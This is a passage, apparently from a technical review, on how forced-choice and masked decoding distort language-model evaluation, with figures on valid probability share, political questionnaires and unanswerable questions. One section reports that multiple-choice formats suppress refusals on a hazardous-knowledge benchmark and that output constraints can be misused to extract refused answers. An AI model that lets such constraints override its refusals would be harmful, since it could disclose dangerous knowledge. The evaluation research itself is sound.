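|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The first version of Mistral 7B shows why accuracy alone is a poor check. Its accuracy scores for the letter and the text differ by less than one point, although the two disagreed on 15.1 per cent of the questions. Some of those disagreements must have cancelled out, with only the letter correct on some questions and only the text on others. On the rest, both were wrong.

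The letter method also gave the smallest Llama 2 model a score on moral scenarios, the subject whose questions it refused to answer. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up study by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports 895 refused questions. The text score of zero shows that a user would get no answers, and the letter score shows which options the model ranked highest, so neither score is simply wrong.

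The follow-up also tested Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2 per cent when its answer was read from the first token and 50.8 per cent when it was read from the text. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the first-token method missed most of what the model could do. One reason is that Gemma usually began with "Answer:", which made its letter the third token. Reading the letter from that later token made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than those from the text.

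In three of the four models, the written answers also changed less than the top letter did when the researchers introduced typing errors or reordered the options. Mistral 7B, which usually began with a letter, was about equally stable on both measures. Adding "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I do not know" to the list changed the top letter on up to nearly 70 per cent of questions, far more often than it changed the written answer. Some of the written answers' stability comes from refusals. A model that refuses whatever the order of the options counts as perfectly consistent, but this is little evidence of how reliably it answers.

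### Questions with no right option

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions in which every option was wrong. One question was 0 + 0, with only 1 and 4 as options. They instructed the models to "Respond solely with A or B", and a model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the correct answer anyway. In one version of the prompt they warned that the answer might be missing, in another they gave no hint, and in a third they told the model to choose regardless. The last column below shows accuracy on ordinary questions with one right option.

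| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | Accuracy with a right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after training on human preferences | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
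| DeepSeekMath-7B, after training on human preferences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models responded without a mask. A mask that allowed only A or B would make every figure in the first three columns zero and remove the large differences between these models.

The Qwen2-Math results suggest that training a model to be helpful can make it less likely to challenge a bad list, but DeepSeekMath passed every time after similar training. The wording of the instruction also matters. Llama 3.1 405B passed 42.5 per cent of the time with the original instruction and averaged 80.2 per cent across six similar ones. When Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one of the nouns every time.

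GPT-4o's result makes it harder to say what a model's own answer is. GPT-4o could do the sums, but it wrote a wrong letter even without a mask. The letter was its reply to that prompt, but it would have given a different answer if asked only for the sum. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a possible explanation in its title. If models do choose the least incorrect option, even a very consistent choice does not show that the model would call that option correct.

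People also choose an answer when no option is right. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. They averaged 26.5 correct answers on the ordinary questions, but 14 of the 50 failed to spot any of the three that had no right option.

### Political questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each of its 62 propositions has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of those papers had used prompts meant to make the model choose.

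When Röttger and colleagues left out that instruction but still listed the four answers, Zephyr and three versions of GPT gave no valid answer to any proposition. Even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to 75.8 per cent of them. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only 6 refused to answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that a side a model takes only when forced is not good evidence about the model.

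They then asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 for longer texts, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. Mistral mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text on 23 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 19. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition, which suggests that the questionnaire format encourages agreement. But the prompts for the longer texts also demanded a clear stance, so this experiment compares two formats more than forced answers with unforced ones.

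The free-text answers also depended on how the request was worded. Rewording it produced contradictory stances on 10 propositions for Mistral and 13 for GPT-3.5, compared with 14 and 23 in multiple choice. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found similar sensitivity in ten newer models, using both multiple-choice and open questions. Replacing a politically loaded term with the other side's term, such as "illegal immigrants" with "undocumented migrants", reversed the model's stance in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for open models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones.

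Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Their main method applied the softmax to the four option tokens alone, which discards the valid share. In a smaller English test, the models first wrote a reply and then chose the option that matched it. This moved the average position 0.65 points left and 0.72 points towards libertarian on scales from −10 to +10, shifts small enough to be due to chance. When the Qwen models reasoned before replying, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These are rough estimates because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two methods.

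Refusals were also rare. Debevc and colleagues found refusal phrases in 0.04 per cent of the replies they checked, although the models were playing an assigned political role, which probably made answering easier. For these models, reasoning may account for more of the difference between forced and free answers than refusals do.

Forced answers can also make a model look moderate when it is ignoring the question. Debevc and colleagues averaged over reversed option orders, which puts a model that responds only to letters or positions at the centre of the compass. Gemma 3 1B ended up there, and its answers leaned in the expected direction exactly half the time, the same as chance. Without the averaging, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian.

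A forced choice can contradict an open answer even when the model has room to reason. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in every trial, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When asked the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, it gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650. The two sets of answers cannot both reflect a sensible estimate of what the water is worth to a household. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling note that a bias from the order or wording could explain the constant yes votes.

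The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded sensibly to the price. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 recommended yes in 0 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Terra in 8 per cent. Alexander and Kling did not ask either model the open question, so it is unknown whether the models' votes would match their open answers.

### The case for forcing a choice

Researchers have to turn free text into data before they can compare it, and a fixed list of answers avoids that step. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass format on these grounds, since the study needed millions of responses and longer replies would have been computationally impractical.

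A fixed list also lets researchers compare models directly with people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models the same situations that an earlier study had given people, such as what to say about a friend's bad cake. The model had to reply with the letter of one of eight phrases. They used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Their statistical method calculates a probability for each phrase in a known set, so it could not have used unrestricted replies unless the researchers first sorted them into the same eight categories.

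Forcing a choice can also reveal differences between models that polite answers hide. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could choose a selfish, generous or balanced option, and every model chose "Balanced" every time. The researchers removed that option because a test on which all models give the same answer cannot rank them. The same reasoning applies to tests of hazardous knowledge, where a refusal could conceal a model's ability to answer. Still, consistently choosing the balanced option is information about a model's behaviour, and the redesigned test no longer records it.

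Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Mind the Gap*. They had 24 models compare pairs of values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that put such values in conflict. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Forcing a choice in those comparisons had evidently produced many preferences that the models would not otherwise have stated.

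However, the preferences that remained predicted the forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings of values rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This supports forcing a choice, because the model's choices in the dilemmas reflected priorities it had stated when it could have given a neutral answer. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

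Forced answers need not be unstable either. Ahnert and colleagues had models predict people's survey answers and measured how well the predictions agreed when the options were reordered or relabelled. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 when the researchers read the first-token probabilities, 0.74 when a mask restricted the answer to a listed option inside JSON, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply. Much of the instability that Wang and colleagues found may therefore come from reading the first token rather than from restricting the answer. A model also has less reason to refuse when it predicts someone else's opinion than when it states its own.

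Researchers have long used forced choice to study people. Economists who study the value of public goods often ask people to vote yes or no at a stated price, and have spent decades working out how to judge the answers when there is no true value to check them against. Alexander and Kling borrow the economists' tests, such as whether support falls as the price rises. But survey researchers have found problems with the format. A review in *GYROval* (2026) quotes the survey methodologist McClendon's warning that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another". According to the same review, studies of language models have produced conflicting results on whether forcing exaggerates or weakens the values they measure.

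### Reporting the valid share with the choice

Some of this dispute could be settled with numbers that scoring programs compute and then discard. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The program requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the option letters and ignores the rest. It estimates the probability of any missing letters from the probability left outside the top 20, then rescales the letters' probabilities to sum to one. If no letter appears among the 20 tokens, it assigns every option the same probability.

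Suppose a question has three options, "A" is the twentieth most probable token at 0.001, and all the tokens below it have a combined probability of 0.0002. The program assigns 0.0001 each to "B" and "C", and after rescaling it records "A" at 83 per cent. If "A" had been one place lower, the program would have recorded 33 per cent for each option. The data would show a strong preference for "A" in the first case and no preference in the second. In both cases the model was about to write something other than the three options, which a valid share of about 0.001 reported beside the result would reveal.

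The share also limits how far the forced result can be from the free one. Let s be the whole-option valid share and q the probability of "agree" after masking. Without the mask, the model answers "agree" immediately with probability s × q. With probability 1 − s, the reply begins some other way and may end in agreement, disagreement or neither. A free reply therefore agrees with a total probability between s × q and s × q + (1 − s). The three propositions below are invented, and all have the same forced result.

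| | Valid share | "Agree" after masking | Lowest possible in free text | Highest possible in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | 0.95 | 80% | 76% | 81% |
| Proposition 2 | 0.40 | 80% | 32% | 92% |
| Proposition 3 | 0.02 | 80% | 1.6% | 99.6% |

A defender of forced choice could cite the first row, where the mask hardly matters, and a critic could cite the third, where the 80 per cent is almost no guide to what the model would write. For a whole questionnaire, the range for the average rate of agreement is as wide as the average probability outside the options. Human polls already report something similar when they list how many people refused to answer.

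Someone still has to read some free replies, because a wide range does not mean that the forced answer is wrong. The unmasked probabilities help choose which replies to read. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so whenever an option letter was the most probable first token, the written reply began with it. The letter and the text could then disagree only if the reply later contradicted its opening, if "A" was an article rather than an option letter, or if the classifier made a mistake. Most mismatches were therefore probably on questions where some other token came first, and a program can identify those questions without generating any text.

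A high valid share is less informative when the prompt already forces a choice. GPT-4o wrote "A" or "B" for nearly every sum where neither option was correct, so its valid share on those questions was presumably high. To find out what it would otherwise have answered, a researcher would have to ask for the sum without listing options.

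## Whether the valid share predicts a good or bad answer

If a low valid share means that an answer is probably wrong, a program can accept the high-share answers and send the rest to a person. Otherwise, that rule wastes the reviewer's time on good answers and lets bad ones through. Wiegreffe and colleagues published the average share and the accuracy for every combination of model, dataset and prompt they tested. Their results include high and low shares with both high and low accuracy.

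| | Mostly right | Close to guessing |
|---|---|---|
| High share | text-davinci-003, everyday reasoning, lettered options: share 99.95%, accuracy 82.8% | curie, everyday reasoning, lettered options: share 98.99%, accuracy 21.0% |
| Low share | curie, everyday reasoning, question only: share 4.0%, accuracy 58.3% | curie, elementary science, question only: share 1.4%, accuracy 29.5% |

Curie is an early GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-003 is a later instruction-tuned one. Guessing would score 20 per cent on the everyday reasoning questions and 25 per cent on the science questions. Curie did far better on the same reasoning questions when its valid share was 4 per cent than when it was 99 per cent, so a high average share does not guarantee a good prompt. The share might still help to identify bad answers when the model and prompt stay the same, but there is much less evidence on that.

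### Wrong answers with a high share

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested three base models (OPT 30B, GPT-3 curie and GPT-3 davinci) and three instruction-tuned ones (davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003) on three datasets, using three prompt formats. The first format contained only the question, and the program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The second also listed the options in a sentence, but the program still compared the full texts. The third gave each option a letter, and the program compared only the letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the question-only and lettered formats, with two worked examples in each prompt.

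| Model | MMLU, question only | MMLU, lettered | CommonsenseQA, question only | CommonsenseQA, lettered | OpenbookQA, question only | OpenbookQA, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 34.7 | 26.8 | 60.0 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.7 | 26.5 | 58.3 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 39.7 | 42.8 | 68.9 | 50.8 | 33.2 | 41.7 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 39.2 | 41.5 | 69.0 | 53.2 | 37.7 | 47.9 |
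| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 | 55.2 | 71.0 | 86.8 | 34.6 | 84.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 82.8 | 44.4 | 81.6 |

When the prompt contained only the question, the average valid share was between 1 and 20 per cent. Adding lettered options raised it above 97 per cent for every model on every dataset. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 became more accurate on all three datasets, by 7 to 50 points, although FLAN-T5's training data had included CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. The two davinci models improved on MMLU and OpenbookQA but lost 16 to 18 points on CommonsenseQA. OPT 30B and curie became less accurate on all three datasets, falling close to chance.

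The letters explain only part of that loss. When the prompt listed the options as text, OPT 30B had already fallen from 60.0 to 34.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, and curie from 58.3 to 39.4. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), on testing base models, points out that lettered options also require the model to compare all the alternatives and then match its choice to a label. Curie had evidently learned to answer with a letter, but not how to choose the correct one.

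Checking that synonyms could not have changed the choice does not help either. With lettered options and eight worked examples, 98.0 per cent of curie's CommonsenseQA answers met that condition, and 21.2 per cent were correct.

The rank correlation between valid share and accuracy across prompts was positive or negative depending on the model and dataset. On MMLU, it was −0.84 for curie and 0.98 for text-davinci-003. For davinci, it was −0.62 on CommonsenseQA and 0.78 on OpenbookQA. One reason is that adding the question to the prompt raised accuracy on MMLU by about 12 points on average but barely changed the valid share.

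All six models are now old. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the GPT-3 models in the first half of 2023, and a current model is unlikely to confuse the letters as curie did. But newer models can have a high valid share and give unreliable answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of questionnaires given to language models, measured how much irrelevant features of the prompt changed the answers. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B put less than 2.2 per cent of their probability outside the options, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for most of the models tested, yet these features changed their answers a great deal.

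A high share can accompany a score that contains no information. In G-Eval, a model rates the quality of a text, such as a summary, with a number. Guo and colleagues found that the prompt ended without a space, so Qwen3-4B assigned the five permitted numbers only about 0.001 per cent of its probability. Putting a space before each number raised the first-step share to 99.4 per cent. However, the tokeniser treats the space as a separate token, so all five options then began with the same token and every text received the same score.

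A model can also give a valid reply to the wrong question. Guo and colleagues tested a grading prompt from OpenCompass, a toolkit for testing models, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and its correct letter. The judge must write A if a candidate's answer is right and B if it is wrong. They compared 500 cases under two option orders. The judge gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the correct option's letter was also the code for that verdict, but only once when they moved the correct option to C or D. It apparently sometimes copied the letter from the quoted question. In OpenCompass's own order, all 1,000 replies were valid verdicts without any mask, so the valid share was presumably high, and neither it nor a format check would have revealed the fault.

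### A high share on questions the model would refuse

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and open versions of WMDP, a 3,668-question test of hazardous knowledge. They sampled ten replies to each open question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B, and identified refusals by their wording. Llama refused in about 10 per cent of its open replies and Qwen in 1.3 per cent.

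For the multiple-choice version they applied no mask, and they counted a question as refused if the most probable next token in the whole vocabulary was not one of the four letters. By this measure both models almost never refused, even on questions they had mostly refused in open form. Llama's accuracy on those questions was about the same as on questions it had never refused. In a subset that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice, the correct letter alone had an average probability of about 0.77, and the token that opened nearly all of Llama's refusals had a probability below 0.01.

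The valid share on that subset was therefore at least 0.77 on average, and a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted most of the answers. A refusal that the multiple-choice format has already prevented doesn't lower the valid share, so a high share doesn't mean the model would have answered the same question in ordinary use.

In safety testing, a multiple-choice score on hazardous knowledge therefore measures what the model knows but is weak evidence of whether it would disclose it. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside such scores. Their evidence comes from two small models and one benchmark, and the wording check may have missed some refusals. People can also misuse output constraints to obtain answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give.

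### Right answers with a low share

The valid share can be low even when the answer is good, because some of the probability can go to synonyms of the valid answers. In the question-only format, text-davinci-003 gave the listed CommonsenseQA answers 20 per cent of its probability, but the most probable of them was correct 75.6 per cent of the time. The rest of the probability may well have gone to other wordings of the same answers.

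The difference in wording can be as small as a space. Guo and colleagues had a model answer 240 reading questions from a short note instead of the full passage. The program scored the option letters with a leading space, but the model would have written them without one.

| | Median share, with space | Accuracy, with space | Median share, no space | Accuracy, no space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note gives the answer | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 97.5% | 1.000 | 98.3% |
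| Note is about another passage | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 41.7% | 1.000 | 45.8% |

Removing the space raised the valid share from almost zero to almost one but left 96 per cent of the choices unchanged. Accuracy depended on whether the note contained the answer. Before the space was removed, the group with the higher valid share was less accurate, though both shares were so small that the difference means little.

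Another of their tests used lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how confident models are in their answers. One of its methods prompts a model to judge its own answer as "(A) True" or "(B) False" and measures the probability of the word "True". On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, three Qwen3 models usually began with the label, "(A" or "(B", and in the median case gave the words "True" and "False" a combined probability of less than one in ten million. Even so, the probability of "True" divided by the sum for the two words predicted well whether the original answer was correct, with an average AUROC of 0.860. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

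Preambles and other routine openings can lower the valid share without affecting the answer. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved most of Nguyen and colleagues' school maths problems under a mask, although it almost never kept to the required format without one. As Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, the share is often low because the format requires a particular bracket or field name at a particular point, not because the model lacks the answer.

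A preamble is harmless if the model already favours the right option before writing it. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" nine times in ten whatever the review says, and otherwise writes the correct label. The valid share is only 0.1, but the correct label is still the most probable of the valid labels. If the model works out its answer during the preamble, or if its first-token probabilities don't reflect its choice, forcing the label early can return a different label from the one it would have written. Wang and colleagues' results for Gemma 7B fit this second pattern, since the model's top first-token letter was right far less often than its written answer.

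### Wrong answers with a low share

The clearest case is the task in which models forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer a question correctly. Guo and colleagues compared the forced forecasts of three Qwen3 models on 240 passages with whether a reader had answered correctly. The valid share was below one half on every passage. After renormalisation, the forecasts had an average AUROC of 0.493, which is no better than guessing. Their average squared error was 0.475, nearly twice the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent.

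These models were about to answer the quoted question, so the low share correctly indicated a problem here. But the same three models had extremely low shares in the true-or-false test on TriviaQA, where the renormalised score worked well. In both cases the low share showed that the program was scoring words the model was not about to write, but only a comparison with known answers showed which score was still useful.

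Reddy and colleagues' equation, which the model answered with 27 instead of 14, is only one example. Wiegreffe and colleagues' data include many wrong answers with low valid shares, but the ranking method may have caused some of the errors. On OpenbookQA, OPT 30B scored 29.2 per cent in the question-only format, with an average valid share of 1.4 per cent. When they ranked the same options by Holtzman and colleagues' adjusted score, the model scored 53.2 per cent. The adjusted ranking does not change the original probabilities, so the valid share was the same for both results.

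Scores given by language models offer a more extreme example, although nobody measured the valid share. Girrbach and colleagues tested whether judges gave the better of two texts a higher score. Prometheus, the judge that did not follow prompts for a bare rating, was right 66 per cent of the time when it wrote out its verdict, 7 per cent when the program used the probability of "yes", and zero per cent when the program averaged the probabilities of the numbers. Random scores would have been right about half the time. An accuracy of zero suggests that the program found no usable probability on the numbers, gave both texts the same score and counted the tie as an error. Recording the valid share would probably have revealed the problem within the first few items.

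### Evidence from individual items

Most of these results compare averages across prompts or tasks, but a review rule requires evidence that low-share items under a given prompt are more likely to be wrong. A higher share can go with lower accuracy across prompts and still go with higher accuracy within one prompt. For example, Curie was much less accurate with lettered options, where its share was high, but its few low-share answers in that format might still have been the worst.

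Guo and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ran lm-polygraph's true-or-false question on 500 MMLU items and measured how well the combined probability of "True" and "False", which is the valid share, predicted whether the model's original answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.617 for Llama-3-8B, so a higher share weakly predicted a correct answer. It was 0.353 for Qwen3-4B, so correct answers tended to have a lower share. Discarding low-share items would therefore have helped a little with Llama but done harm with Qwen.

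On 387 of the 500 items, Qwen's most probable next token was an option letter from the quoted question. On those items, the letter tended to be more probable when the original answer was correct, which left less probability for "True" and "False". This may explain why Qwen's valid share tended to be lower for correct answers.

The same data show that combining the share with the score can spoil a good score. Lm-polygraph uses the plain probability of "True", which is

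P(True) = valid share × renormalised probability of "True".

For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the renormalised probability alone had an AUROC of 0.859, while its product with the valid share had 0.185, which is far worse than guessing. Storing the two values separately is therefore safer than multiplying them. Even this test is indirect, because it measures whether the share predicts the correctness of an earlier answer, not whether the forced "True" or "False" was the right verdict.

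Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had the data to test this more directly. Lin combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 raters, and compared their ratings of 189 interviews with the participants' own questionnaires. The program recorded the total probability on the options before renormalisation, as a measure of whether the model was following the format. But all the scores and decisions used the renormalised probabilities, and the paper does not report error rates by valid share.

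Lin tested a rule based on how close each decision was. With each rater's cut-off reset using 40 participants whose questionnaire scores were known, single raters classified 75 per cent of the remaining people correctly. When the raters left out the cases nearest their cut-offs, which left 71 per cent of people, accuracy rose to 82 per cent. Being near a cut-off resembles having a small gap between the top two options, because in both cases a slight change would reverse the decision. This kind of rule doesn't use the valid share.

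However, leaving out difficult cases can disproportionately exclude the people most likely to need help. A related rule, which kept only people on whom at least 80 per cent of raters agreed, left 21 of 45 people who had screened positive without a decision, compared with 22 of 104 who had screened negative. A rule based on the valid share would need to be checked for the same problem.

Researchers who study abstention, or when a model should withhold an answer, usually judge a rule by its coverage (the proportion of questions answered) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether to show an answer from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, a trained selector answered more questions than a calibrated confidence filter and had a lower error rate among the questions it answered. The answers were free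 text, so there was no fixed set of options and no valid share to test.

Multiple-choice studies of abstention use other signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option questions, repeated them with an added option to abstain, and modelled abstention from the models' confidence and the questions' difficulty. Abstaining was a valid reply in the second round, so a model certain to abstain would have a valid share near one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) normalises the probabilities of the four letters before calculating confidence, which removes the valid share from its confidence measure. None of these studies reports how often forced answers were wrong at different levels of valid share.

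### An experiment that would settle the question

In the missing experiment, researchers would give several current models the same items twice under the same prompt, once with the mask and once without, and record the valid share for every item. They would report how often the masked answer was wrong in each band of share, such as below 0.001, from 0.001 to 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9, and above 0.9. For options longer than one token, they would need the whole-option share as well as the first-step share. Most of the models would probably have to be ones that researchers can run themselves, because full probabilities aren't available for many closed models.

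The main alternative to the share as a predictor is the gap between the top two options after renormalisation, which a program can calculate from the masked probabilities alone. In the earlier example, the two product reviews both had a gap of 0.5, but their shares were 0.04 and 0.96. The experiment should compare items like these, with similar gaps and very different shares. If the low-share items are wrong more often, the share adds information. If the error rates are the same, a developer who cares only about accuracy could use the gap and ignore the share. The gap has to be measured after renormalisation because the gap before masking equals the renormalised gap multiplied by the share, so it already depends on the share.

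The comparison has to be made within one prompt at a time, or it could repeat the confusion in the curie results, where the format changed both the share and the accuracy. It would also help to fix the obvious formatting faults first and report those items separately. Otherwise, thousands of harmless low shares caused by a missing space could hide a smaller group in which the model would have generated something other than a valid answer.

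Distinguishing an error rate of 20 per cent from one of 30 per cent takes about 290 items per band, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Six bands would need at least 1,740 items per model and prompt, and probably many more, because most items under a good prompt will fall into the top band. Researchers could first measure the valid share on a large pool of items, which requires no generated text, and then choose items from every band.

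With the unmasked replies, we can separate two kinds of failure, a wrong answer and a forced answer that doesn't match the free reply. For each item, a person or a tested classifier would record whether the free reply reached an option, whether it was correct, and whether it matched the forced answer. A low valid share might predict a mismatch much better than an error. Items on which the free reply declines to answer should have their own column, since many of them may have no correct option.

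## What to do when the valid share is low

A low valid share is a reason to sample a few unmasked replies to the affected items and see what the model would have written. These replies usually show the cause, and each cause needs a different remedy. Some remedies improve the answers, but others only make the model more likely to begin with a valid token, which raises the valid share without changing the answers.

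| What the free replies contain | Remedy | Effect on the valid share | Effect on the answer | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray spaces, another format or other wordings | Correct the prompt and list the options | Often a large rise | Varies | A few prompt tokens |
| Working or explanation before the answer | Free text first, then a mask on the answer | Rises | Usually better on reasoning tasks | From about ten tokens to twice as many |
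| A refusal, or a reply that no option fits | A valid way to say so | Rises | Fewer forced errors, but some lost answers | Very little |
| Valid beginnings with improbable endings | A sampler that corrects for the mask | None | Small gains so far | Up to ten times slower |

### State the format and list the options

The prompt should name the format, list every option exactly as it is spelled in the mask, and end where the answer should begin. These changes take little work, and a developer should make them first because the valid share depends heavily on the prompt. Some only raise the share, as removing the stray space did in Guo and colleagues' reading test.

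Worked examples in the required format can help nearly as much as a mask. Reddy and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B answered school maths problems from GSM8K correctly in valid JSON. It did so 13.3 per cent of the time with instructions alone, 48.2 per cent with three examples, and 49.4 per cent with a mask. For the largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, the mask lowered the rate from 91.1 per cent with instructions alone to 86.4 per cent. But on a task that required an unusual logical notation, prompting produced usable correct answers at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with 15 to 23 per cent for the mask.

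A better prompt may not restore the reasoning that a format request disrupts. Lee and colleagues found that most of the accuracy loss remained after they added schema descriptions and examples. Listing lettered options can even make answers worse, as it did for curie, an early GPT-3 model. Developers should therefore check accuracy on items with known answers after each prompt change.

### Let the model work before it answers

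If the model works through the problem in its free replies, the mask is probably forcing it to answer too early. Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding, in which the model first writes a draft with no mask. The software then adds the draft to the prompt, and the same model or a smaller one writes the final output under the mask. The mask permits the same tokens as before, but their probabilities change because the model now predicts them from a prompt that contains a worked solution.

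The table gives the percentage of replies that were both correct and valid, except in the last column, which counts correct drafts in any format.

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, mask only | MATH500, draft first | MATH500, draft alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 | 54.2 |
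| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

Every model improved on both tasks, even though the schema in the mask-only runs already had a field for working before the answer. But the method let the models write more tokens, which explains part of the gain. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens on MATH500, the 1.5B model's gain shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4. The 1B model still gained 9.4 points and the 8B model 3.6. The token limit may have cut off useful working, since the 8B model scored 29.2 per cent with drafts of up to 256 tokens and 35.0 per cent with drafts of up to 2,048.

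The masked step also loses some correct answers. In four models tested on MATH500, a correct draft led to a correct final answer 73 to 84 per cent of the time. A wrong draft did so at most 3.3 per cent of the time, so the draft still needs to be checked. On the same task, four models took 13 to 46 per cent longer with a draft than with the mask alone.

The results also give some reason to doubt that a higher valid share is what improves the answers. The 1B model's average share rose from 0.46 to 0.82 and its accuracy by 6.0 points, while the 3B model's share rose only from 0.70 to 0.74 but its accuracy rose by 11.4 points. Reddy and colleagues say that larger rises in the share went with larger gains in accuracy, but in their figures for the six models, larger rises tend to go with smaller gains. They also report a correlation of 0.71 between share and correctness across drafts, but easy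 questions could produce such a correlation, because a model is likely to be both more predictable and more often right on them.

Choosing among several drafts for the same question is a better test of whether a higher share itself improves the score. When the software took five drafts and kept the one whose masked output had the highest shares, the 3B model scored 47.0 per cent and the 8B model 35.2, each only 0.2 points better than with a single draft. A majority vote scored 50.0 and 39.4 per cent. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the worked solution, and the higher share is largely a side effect.

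Lee and colleagues tested a similar two-pass method on six open models. They first asked the model for an answer without mentioning a format, then asked it in a second call to convert that answer to the required format. Compared with requesting the format in a single call, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The second call roughly doubled the number of tokens.

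Extended thinking, in which a model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply, gave a larger average gain of 9.2 points but was less reliable. It produced 43 significant improvements and 11 significant losses, and 8 of the losses were on logic puzzles. Thinking did not help with writing in LaTeX, whereas the two-pass method reduced Qwen3-8B's loss in quality from 13.7 points to 6.1.

### Start the mask at the right moment

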